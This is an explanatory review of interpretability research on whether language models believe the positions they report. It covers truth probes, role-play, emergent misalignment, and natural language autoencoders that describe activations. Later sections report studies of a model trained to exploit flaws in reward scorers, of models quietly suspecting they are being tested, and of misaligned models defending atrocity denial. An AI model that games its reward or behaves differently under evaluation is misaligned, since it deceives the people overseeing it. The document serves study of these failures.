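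They trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B, the parts of the model that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true in the story. Most heads contained no information about Noor's belief, but probes on one group in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy. Some heads contained information about both.

Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations in a direction that represented "the character believes this, and it is false". Mistral's accuracy about characters' false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy about their true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. It got both versions right for 58% of stories, up from 31%. Pushes in random directions had almost no effect, so the model seems to use the information these probes detect. The evidence from a second model, DeepSeek-7B, is weaker. Its accuracy on false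 beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but it got both versions right in 38% of cases, up from 37%, so the push may mostly have biased it towards one kind of answer.

The "oracle" label is also a weak proxy for the model's own belief, because the model can learn what is in the pitcher just by keeping track of the story. Nothing in the voting essay establishes whether voting should be compulsory. Still, the study shows that a model can represent a claim as somebody's belief without representing it as a fact, which it would need to do to report the essay without endorsing it.

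### Fifteen people from history

Sturgeon and colleagues studied models speaking as people with false beliefs. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B on 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types of people, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin's believed set included the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. Because both sets are false, a probe that measures only truth should score them alike. If scores rose only for the believed set, that would suggest that the persona had affected what the model treats as true.

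The researchers changed the models in five ways:

- Prompting: a description told the model who it was, when it lived and what it could know.
- Examples in context: up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, without the name.
- In-character fine-tuning: further training on 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had written as the person.
- Open Character Training: the researchers described the character's voice and outlook, used DPO to make answers in that character more likely than the model's own, then fine-tuned the model on the character's descriptions of itself.
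- Emergent misalignment: training on narrow bad behaviour, here mostly harmful medical advice, that makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The model trained on insecure code, described earlier, is another case. This change involved no historical persona.

They also ran two belief-depth tests. In one, the researchers wrote a false claim into the model's side of the conversation and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model recorded whether the model defended the claim. In the other, the model answered a further question whose answer depended on the claim, and the judge recorded whether it reasoned as if the claim were true. These are the main results for Llama:

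| Change | Probe shift towards "true" | Claims defended | Claims reasoned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After in-character fine-tuning, the models identified themselves as the right person 98.4% of the time, according to judges. But when challenged, they usually withdrew the person's false beliefs, often while staying in character, as when the model playing Darwin gave up the aether. The same models defended 64.9% of claims that were both true and accepted at the time.

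Prompted models adopted the persona every time and defended the false beliefs even less often. With 32 examples in context, the models identified as the person only about half the time, so a small probe shift in that setting is weaker evidence about role-play.

Role-play prompting raised the probe scores of statements the person would have believed by 0.86 on the raw scale, relative to those the person would have rejected, but they stayed close to the other falsehoods and well below the truths. Part of such a shift may have little to do with the persona. When the researchers put facts in the context, the relative shift on Llama at an earlier layer was 0.88 with biographical facts about the right person, 0.67 with biographical facts about other personas, and about 0.35 with encyclopedia facts. On Qwen, only facts about the right person produced a shift in the expected direction.

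Open Character Training had a deeper effect. It made Llama more willing to defend old errors and also 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern truths. We can't say how large the internal change was, because training also rotated the direction that separates true statements from false ones. At layer 56, the believed statements gained 0.20 relative to the rejected ones on a probe retrained on the new model, but only 0.04 on the original probe. Keeping the original direction and recalibrating its scale gave a gain of 0.39. All three figures are positive, so there probably was a shift.

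### Different statements for different models

The table's figures for emergent misalignment and in-character fine-tuning come from different statements, so they don't show that emergent misalignment changes a model's beliefs five or six times as much. Sturgeon and colleagues tested personas on errors typical of their time, because the character ought to believe them. A misaligned model has no period or biography, so they tested it on 13 other categories, from conspiracy theories to simple geography. The +0.28 is the average for two of these categories, made up of statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible.

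Those two categories also moved the most. The published figures for all 13 categories average about +0.11 for Llama, which is still more than in-character fine-tuning produced but roughly the same as Open Character Training. However, the Open Character Training figure measures how far the believed statements moved relative to the rejected ones, while the other two figures are plain changes in score.

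The behavioural figures for emergent misalignment cover all 13 categories, so they don't describe the same statements as the +0.28 either. Misaligned models readily defended false claims of every kind, including harmless ones in the same category as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", where the probe's score barely changed. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret this as a general rigidity about whatever the model has just said. Rigidity can't be the whole explanation, because Llama defended misaligned falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56% against 35%). Still, a high defence rate alone is poor evidence that a model represents a claim as true.

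The amount of training data doesn't explain the contrast between misalignment and role-play. Llama trained on 7,049 in-character answers as Ada Lovelace, matching the amount of misalignment data, defended her false beliefs 3.3% of the time. The misaligned model defended its own false claims 45.8% of the time. The probe shifts were +0.17 for the Lovelace model and +0.44 for the misaligned model, again on different statements.

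### Endorsement and truth as separate directions

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate the false statements a persona would have believed from those it would have rejected. The probe was right 95.2% of the time, so the activations carry information about what a person from the period would endorse.

They then measured the cosine similarity between this probe's direction and the truth probe's. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was −0.003 here, closer to zero than the roughly 0.023 they would expect from two random directions. The truth probe also gave both kinds of falsehood similar scores, −1.10 for the believed ones and −0.97 for the rejected ones, compared with +0.41 for truths from the same period.

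For the voting essay, this would mean that a model can represent "the author would accept this" without shifting its representation of the claim towards "true". A researcher who found only the first representation would have evidence that the model had followed the author, but not that it agreed with her.

However, the endorsement probe may not detect endorsement. The believed statements are mostly abandoned theories and common misconceptions, while the rejected ones include invented historical events. A probe could separate them by subject or style, and Sturgeon and colleagues call the direction an "era-topic" axis elsewhere in the paper. The near-zero cosine shows that the endorsement and truth probes detect different things. To test whether the first detects endorsement, the researchers could use two authors who disagree about the same sentences and check whether the probe's output reverses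 when the author changes.

### When a conversation reverses the probe

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, got results that seem to contradict the historical-persona study. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and questions with yes/no answers. They put each question to the model, wrote "Yes" or "No" into its reply, and read the activations at that word. Doing this for both answers let them see how the model represented each one, whichever it would have chosen itself. They summarised the results with a margin:

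margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, a⁻ is the other answer, and the sum runs over all the questions. If the factual answer scores 2 and the other scores −1, that question adds 3. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 1, the question adds −2. A negative total means the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual. A shift that changes both answers' scores by the same amount cancels out.

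Lampinen and colleagues first tested the probe on a script in which a user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers. The script included two examples. The margin for unrelated science questions then became negative. The probe had apparently learned to recognise the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. To correct this, the researchers trained a new probe on answers from ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to identify the factual answer in both.

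They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The corrected probe's margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but turned negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The representations reversed in much the same way when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation.

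In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in what the model knows. That seems right, since a settled view wouldn't reverse whenever the speaker changed. Adding an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the model criticised its earlier replies, moved the margin back towards the factual answers, but it did not become positive.

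Stories had much less effect. In these tests, the model's reply contained a story the user had asked for. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin, and one about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious changed it somewhat more. The text appeared in the model's own turn, as in the conversations, but the request made clear that it was fiction. This is encouraging for explanations of essays, which normally also make clear that the claims are someone else's, but Lampinen and colleagues didn't test an essay or an attributed summary.

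### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies involve role-play, but they measured it in different ways:

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probe training | Plain true and false statements | Yes/no answers, with and without opposite day |
| Claims tested | Errors typical of a historical period | Questions on the conversation's topic, some about the model itself |
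| Where the probe reads | End of a statement in the user's turn | "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn |
| Context | A description, biographical facts, or fine-tuning | A dialogue in which the model asserts related claims |
| Main measure | How far falsehoods move towards truths | Whether the factual answer still outscores the other |

The context probably explains most of the disagreement. A prompt that tells a model it is Darwin needn't mention the aether, whereas the chakra conversation is entirely about chakras. Lampinen and colleagues used the same probe, with the same placement, for general questions and questions on the topic, and only the readings for the topic questions reversed. Like Sturgeon and colleagues' statements, the general questions concerned things the preceding text hadn't discussed, and the readings for both stayed mostly the same.

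The turn in which a statement appears may also contribute. An answer in the model's turn is spoken by the model's character, while a statement in the user's turn is spoken by someone else, so activations on the answer may carry information about whether it suits the character. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results hardly changed when they moved the statements to the model's turn, which counts against placement as the main cause.

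Another problem is that the answers to some of the consciousness questions depend on who is speaking. If Gemma is playing a conscious machine, the right answer for that character to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) is "yes", whereas the claim about the aether is false whoever makes it. This dependence on the speaker could explain part of the reversal in the consciousness conversation, but it helps less with claims about what chakras can do.

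An experiment could separate these explanations by having "Darwin" discuss the aether for ten turns in some runs and barnacles in others. The researcher would then apply the truth probe to the aether claim, both in the user's turn and in the model's. If the topic matters, the probe's reading should change only after the aether conversation, regardless of whose turn contains the claim.

Together, the two studies suggest that a probe reading for the voting essay could shift while the model discusses compulsory voting as a supporter, then shift back afterwards. If so, a single reading taken just after the model explains the position in its own voice would be weak evidence that it endorses the position. Readings taken before the essay, after an explanation that attributes the position to others, and after a request to argue the other side would be much more informative.

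### Truth, likelihood and coherence

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that truth probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text, or how well it fits the surrounding text. True statements tend to have both properties, so a probe trained on simple facts could rely on either one. This matters for the historical errors, which had a calibrated score of 0.43 on Llama after in-character fine-tuning. The lift was only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, while ordinary falsehoods average 0 on this scale. Llama presumably doesn't partly believe in the aether, but many books once described it as real, and claims about it sound scientific.

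Coherence could also explain much of what happened in the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues mention an argument that models learn a truth direction because true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. A probe that reads this direction might actually measure whether a claim fits the preceding text. After pages of praise for chakras, another claim in their favour would fit, but the fit of a claim about the speed of sound wouldn't change. A text labelled as fiction would have less influence on which claims fit outside it. This explanation is consistent with their results, but they didn't test it against the role-play account.

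The results for individual statements are some evidence that the probe measures something relevant to endorsement. In models with in-character fine-tuning, the rate of defending a claim rose from about 7% for claims one standard deviation below the average probe score to 27% for those one standard deviation above. More plausible claims might simply be easier to defend, so Sturgeon and colleagues repeated the analysis using how much training changed each score, and found a weaker relationship. But the scores came from layer 30, where results on the chat-format check were at chance, and within the categories used for misaligned models, the change in score didn't predict defence at all.

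Interventions can help show whether a model uses what a probe reads. Lampinen and colleagues pushed Gemma's activations, just before it answered, along a direction that normally made it say "yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it say "no" more often. This shows that a direction's effect can change within one conversation, so researchers who calibrate a probe on short prompts shouldn't assume that it means the same thing after a long essay. The experiment doesn't show whether the truth probe's reading affects the answer, because Lampinen and colleagues took that reading only once the answer was in place.

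### The missing ground truth

To check a belief probe, researchers would need examples where they already knew what the model believed. Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined way to establish this. Labels such as "true" and "false" reflect what people know, which may not match what the model believes, since it may be mistaken, may never have learned the fact, or may represent something the labellers don't know.

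Smith and colleagues show why a model's answer in a neutral conversation may not carry over to another context. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. The effect was much weaker when they asked it to pretend to be Qwen. In other scenarios, they gave Gemini implausible roles, then told it that it could stop role-playing and asked about its identity. It almost always gave its real one. They suggest that the plain statement changed what Gemini believed about itself, while the implausible roles were only a performance. If so, a probe that classified "I am Qwen" as true would correctly identify Gemini's belief, even though the claim is false.

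Training a belief into a model doesn't provide the missing labels either, because to find out whether the training had worked, researchers would have to use the same questions and probes they wanted to check.

Smith and colleagues compare the problem to working out what an animal believes. We can often infer this from what the animal does, because we have a fair idea of what it wants. With a model, we are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. In an ordinary chat, it also does little except produce text, so there may be no other action that could contradict its words. They think models that carry out tasks with tools may provide better evidence, although the behaviour of such models has more possible explanations.

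Probes can still be useful. Smith and colleagues treat a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. On that view, researchers can evaluate a probe without comparing it with a hidden fact, by testing whether its readings predict what the model will defend, advise and do in new situations better than the model's words alone. Sturgeon and colleagues' data suggest that the readings can help for some role-playing models, but their correlation with defending a claim was only 0.21.

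### Facts and values

Almost all of this evidence concerns facts. Sturgeon and colleagues' instructions for writing the persona statements excluded subjective beliefs and anything still debatable today, so the study deliberately leaves out contested positions. Darwin's supposed errors are claims that modern science has settled. Whether a language model is conscious is more openly disputed, but Lampinen and colleagues had to treat one answer as factual to calculate a margin.

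Lampinen and colleagues also trained a separate probe on yes/no questions about ethics, and its margin also became negative on opposite day. They saw the same reversal in Qwen3 14B. Their main experiments on longer conversations used only the factuality probe. The ethics result therefore shows that an instruction to reverse moral answers can make a probe for them fail, but it doesn't show how a moral view changes when someone argues against it.

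The other evidence on values comes from the misaligned models, because several of their 13 categories contain moral claims. On Llama, claims that endorse violence, such as that torture is a legitimate way to get intelligence, moved towards "true" by 0.03. Claims that endorse crime moved by 0.07 and claims in favour of betraying people by 0.13, compared with 0.01 for the factual controls. On Qwen 3 8B, the claims about betrayal moved slightly towards "false". Yet the misaligned models defended such claims at high rates. Training may have changed what they said about right and wrong more than what they represented. It could equally be that a probe trained on plain facts measures moral judgement poorly.

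Nearly everyone also rejects most of these claims, so the researchers could label them false without much controversy. They can't do that for "Voting should be compulsory". A researcher could train one probe on settled facts, another on widely shared moral judgements, and a third on which claims various named authors accept, then apply all three to the essay's conclusion before and after the model explains it. If only the author probe's output changed, that would suggest the model represented the essayist's view without adopting it. If the moral probe's output changed as well, the model might have come to endorse the law. Alternatively, the probe might detect what most people approve of, and the essay might have made compulsory voting look more popular.

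## Explanations trained to describe a model's internal states

A truth probe scores a claim that a researcher has chosen in advance. A verbalizer, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, can mention things nobody thought to ask about. Suppose a researcher gives a verbalizer the activations of a model that has just read the voting essay, and the verbalizer writes: "Case for compulsory voting. The comparison with jury service is weak." The first sentence restates the essay, while the second looks like the assessment of the model that read it. But the verbalizer might have worked out what the essay said from the activations and then made its own judgment of the comparison.

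This is hard to rule out because the verbalizer is often a copy of the model it describes (the subject model) and probably has similar opinions. It could write a believable account of the subject's opinion even if the subject wasn't assessing the argument.

Some training targets also reward a verbalizer for recovering the text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes verbalizers that answer questions about activations. They learn partly from questions about the subject model's instructions, such as what tone it should use, and partly by predicting the tokens just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

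### Answering from the recovered text

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalizers provide information that isn't in the input text. They define privileged information as information that researchers can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

Patchscopes inserts the studied model's activations for one token into a model with no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations for every token into a model trained to answer questions about them. In the study, both methods had to answer factual questions about something the studied model had read, such as which currency a country uses.

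The researchers first gave the same questions and the original text to an ordinary copy of the model, with no activations. They then trained another copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 8.8 million passages to reproduce a text from its activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer from this recovered text. These are the shares of correct answers for Llama:

| Question | LIT, from activations | Original text only | Recovered text only |
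|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's maker | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Patchscopes averaged 0.38. A verbalizer could match LIT's average by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. LIT may not work this way, and it did better on the two questions about athletes, but these benchmarks can't show that a verbalizer recovers anything beyond the text.

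To separate the two models' knowledge, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained the subject model on biographies of invented people. LIT identified the person's country 72% of the time when the biographies matched what people might guess from a name, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts. Neither method got any answers right when the names and facts were both made up.

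The reverse test used a verbalizer that had learned about the invented people and a subject that hadn't. LIT answered between 12% and 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the topic, although the subject's activations couldn't have contained the facts. Each topic had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers were probably guesses.

The researchers conclude that verbalizers' answers often reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge instead of the subject model's. But the failures may be only partly due to the verbalizers. In a version where both models had learned the facts, a simple probe on the activations did only about as well as LIT, so the activations may have contained little readable information about those facts. The researchers still consider verbalizers promising, but want tests that control for where an answer came from.

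Text inversion means rewriting the input instead of reading the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls it the usual objection to such methods. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) say in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that it makes activation oracles hard to evaluate.

### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder turns data into a code and then rebuilds the data from the code. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used English text as the code. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like this:

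1. The subject model reads a text, and the researchers record its activations, h, at one token and one layer.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description, z, of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor reads only z and produces an estimate of the original activations, R(z).
4. Training adjusts both models to bring R(z) closer to h.

The loss is the average squared distance between the two:

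loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose the loss is 0.12, and always guessing h̄ would give an average squared error of 0.40. The FVE is then 1 − 0.12/0.40 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1, and always guessing h̄ has an FVE of 0.

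A plain copy of the subject can't serve as the starting verbalizer because it has never received activations in place of a word and writes nonsense when it does. In the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 read truncated texts and wrote descriptions of them. The verbalizer learned to produce each description from the subject's activations at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learned to produce those activations from the description. This brought the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4.

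Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call these descriptions summaries, but the prompt asked Opus to imagine a language model reading the text and list the features that model would use to predict what came next. Opus never saw the activations, so training on these targets rewards plausible guesses based on the text. For the voting essay, a target might mention that the author has just conceded a drawback and that a conclusion should follow. If the subject found the jury comparison weak, the target would include this only if Opus happened to guess it.

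The second stage uses reinforcement learning, without written targets. The verbalizer writes several descriptions and gets a higher reward for those that help the reconstructor approximate h more closely. Mentioning the subject's doubt about the jury comparison would now increase the reward if it helped to rebuild the activations. The Claude NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

Quoting the essay could also earn a high reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quoted the input, but they argue that a description can't copy a whole training text because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. The voting essay has fewer than 100 words, so a verbalizer could copy all of it.

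The reward also doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the first stage, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. The researchers therefore also penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from the style it learned in the first stage. Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. In the same way, people can use the nickname "Tiny" to pick out a very large man.

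More training doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps. The descriptions quickly got better at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a maths problem. After roughly the first 100 steps they got worse at both, even as reconstruction improved. The researchers suggest that information more useful for reconstruction may have displaced these details.

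### False details

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, or invented details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the texts. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and even the false claims were usually related to the text.

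True claims were more likely than false ones to appear in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout the second stage.

These checks cover only claims about the text. A researcher can tell from the voting essay whether it mentions juries, but not whether the model found the comparison weak.

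It is also unclear whether descriptions can distinguish between two nearly identical accounts. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used one NLA's reconstructor to score descriptions. It scored a description of the right activation above descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it scored the original higher only 60.2% of the time.

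That test had 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the result isn't clearly better than guessing. Denamganaï also assumed that the original descriptions were true, though some probably contained errors. The finding still matters here because "the author favours compulsory voting" and "the model favours compulsory voting" differ by only one word.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final training stage in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded accurate statements and penalised inaccurate ones. When they had tried a similar reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. In the final stage, Opus 4.8 neither rewarded nor penalised claims about the model's inner state, because it couldn't check them. This reward therefore makes an NLA more accurate about the text without directly making it more accurate about the model's assessment of the text.

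### Editing a description

Researchers can test whether a description captures something the model uses by changing the description and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description suggested that Claude planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme.

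The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two results, Δ. They then pushed Claude's activations in that direction:

new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the push. When the push was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers reported a success rate of roughly 50%, and some of the endings were odd or broken.

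This edit put the word "mouse" into the description, so the push might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A formula in Claude's instructions rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the formula and pushed the activations to match. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than after random pushes. However, Claude's original tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public API.

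Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captured a belief behind Claude's choice. Šekrst and Geld more cautiously suggest that the push might act like a new instruction that even numbers incur a penalty, in which case the state could represent the task rather than a belief. A similar push from "the jury comparison is weak" to "the jury comparison is strong" might make a model praise the comparison in the same way an instruction to praise it would.

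### Unspoken suspicion of a test

We can't directly observe whether a model suspects that researchers are testing it, just as we can't observe whether it agrees with an essay. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions in ways that should raise or lower Claude Opus 4.6's suspicion, and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any indicated that Claude suspected a test.

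- They compared evaluations with ordinary use. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those Claude never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rate of 26% for one coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.
- They pushed Claude's activations towards or away from a state associated with being tested. The flagged share rose or fell to match.
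- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. The flagged share fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the drops were small enough to be noise.

The percentages are useful for comparing conditions, but a rate of 26% doesn't mean that Claude was 26% sure. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the NLA flagged suspicion less often than Claude stated it, apparently because the 50 tokens often didn't include the relevant part of a long answer.

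Šekrst and Geld object that the descriptions might track how artificial a prompt looks, which would also change under all these conditions. The same approach would have a similar problem with the voting essay. If a researcher added evidence for or against compulsory voting and the descriptions became more or less favourable, they might have changed just because the text had.

### Predicting the effects of interventions

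Another approach is to train models on answers that researchers can measure. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, left the subject model fixed and trained copies of it, along with other models, to answer questions about it. They used three designs:

| Design | Example of a question | How they found the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feature description | What kind of input activates this direction? | Searched for the description that best predicted when the direction was active |
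| Activation patching | If activations from "Rome is the capital of" replace some of those from "Paris is the capital of", does the answer change, and to what? | Replaced the activations and ran the model |
| Input ablation | If we remove "Hint: A" from this multiple-choice question, does the answer change, and to what? | Removed the hint and ran the model |

In activation patching and input ablation, the explanation has to match what the subject model does after the intervention, so restating the text isn't enough to get the right answer.

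A trained copy of Qwen3-8B correctly predicted the full outcome of activation patching on the original model 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama 3.1 8B with the same training. For input ablation, the copy was correct 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Without this training, Qwen scored 5.0% on activation patching and 8.9% on input ablation. Li, Guo and colleagues call the advantage of the subject's own copy "privileged access".

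The feature descriptions show that models other than the subject can also have access to its internal states. When Llama 3.1 8B was the subject, a copy of it scored 76.2 out of 100 for matching the reference descriptions. The older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.1, and Qwen scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 74.1 at best. The researchers suggest that having activations similar to the subject's helps a model describe its features.

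The advantage in input ablation also has a simpler explanation than access to internal states. A copy of Qwen is likely to predict correctly which answer Qwen would choose without the hint, because it would probably choose the same one. Llama has to learn Qwen's tendencies from the training examples. This still makes the copy a better explainer, but it doesn't show that its explanations are based on how the answer was produced.

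For the voting essay, a researcher could ask a model whether it would still call the jury comparison weak if the sentence about turnout were missing, then delete the sentence to check the model's answer. Training on many such questions might teach a model which parts of a text affect its assessments. A correct answer still would not show whether the model endorses an assessment or only writes it.

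### Separating the essay from the model's assessment

The experiments in this section involved things like currencies, rhymes and multiple-choice hints. None used a contested position, but their controls could be adapted for the voting essay.

#### The text-only baseline

Two groups would predict how the subject will assess the jury comparison. One would receive only the essay, and the other would also receive the verbalizer's descriptions. If the descriptions don't improve the predictions, this test gives us no reason to think they reveal the subject's assessment.

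Karvonen and colleagues ran this kind of comparison with their prompt edits, described earlier. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and predicted whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into labelled features, did not improve its predictions, though their output sometimes helped and sometimes misled it. For the edits that did affect behaviour, the causal link appeared explicitly in the NLA's output only 0.6% of the time.

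Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of a student writing in English. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Its activations therefore contained information that it did not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone, so anyone testing whether a description goes beyond the essay should use a strong model for the text-only baseline.

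#### The same text under different models

A researcher could train one copy of a model to favour compulsory voting and another to oppose it, then have both read the same essay. A single verbalizer, trained only on the original model, would describe each copy's activations. Since the essay and the verbalizer would be the same, a consistent difference between the descriptions would have to come from the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues propose a related test, in which the subject model and the verbalizer would give different answers to the same input.

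This seems feasible, because NLAs can work on modified versions of the model they were trained on. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that lightly fine-tuned models didn't need a new NLA, although reconstruction became noticeably worse for the largest model they tested.

The closest evidence so far comes from models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that unchanged verbalizers, applied to twelve such models, included the word in their descriptions at between 14% and 27% of positions. The verbalizers might have inferred the word from hints in the text, but Bazzani and Mossing found in similar models that it appeared most often at the start of the reply, before the model had written any hints.

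The verbalizer should not be trained on the altered model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the systems that score models' answers. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA discovered this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without one. But the NLA had started as a copy of the altered model, so the verbalizer might have drawn on its own knowledge of those flaws.

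Finding no difference would be weak evidence that the two models assess the essay in the same way. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether an oracle can put it into words. It also studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

#### Causal edits

If a description says that the model finds the jury comparison weak, a researcher could change "weak" to "strong", shift the activations to match, and ask the model for its verdict on the essay. As a control, the researcher would edit a statement about the author's confidence instead. If both edits make the verdict equally favourable, shifting the activations probably has a general effect on tone.

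The researcher should also ask the model whether service in the citizens' assembly described earlier should be compulsory. The model should be more willing to say yes if the push made it accept the reasoning behind the jury comparison, but its answer should change little if the push only made it praise the essay.

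## What training targets teach about reported positions

Fine-tuning a model on thousands of example explanations of opinion essays might teach it to misreport positions it rejects, for instance because raters preferred summaries that corrected the author. It might also teach the model to hold the positions it explains, because the examples state them as true. If a developer stops the misreporting by deleting every correction and disclaimer, the second problem could get worse, because the remaining text may assert the authors' claims without objection.

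### The gap after each stage of training

The developers of the Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 models publish checkpoints from successive stages of fine-tuning, so Zahraei and colleagues could measure the FaithGap after each one. The models first imitate example answers, then go through DPO, and finally through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems. These are the gaps in percentage points:

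| Model | After imitation | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap grew because models got worse at reporting opposing documents. During DPO, Tulu-3 70B's accuracy on these fell from 92.9% to 65.5%, while its accuracy on confirming documents barely changed. On subjective topics, the gap stayed within 3 points of zero for all four models at every stage.

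Zahraei and colleagues say that DPO trained away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the overrides visible. Their figures for Tulu-3 70B on safety topics don't support this. Silent inversion was already a more common failure than hedging before DPO. After DPO, inversions rose from 6.2% of summaries to 46.9%, and hedging also rose slightly, from 2.3% to 4.9%.

The researchers also examined which summaries a model considers likely. They sampled 128 summaries per prompt from the final OLMo-3 7B model, labelled each as accurate or not, and had the checkpoint from each stage score them:

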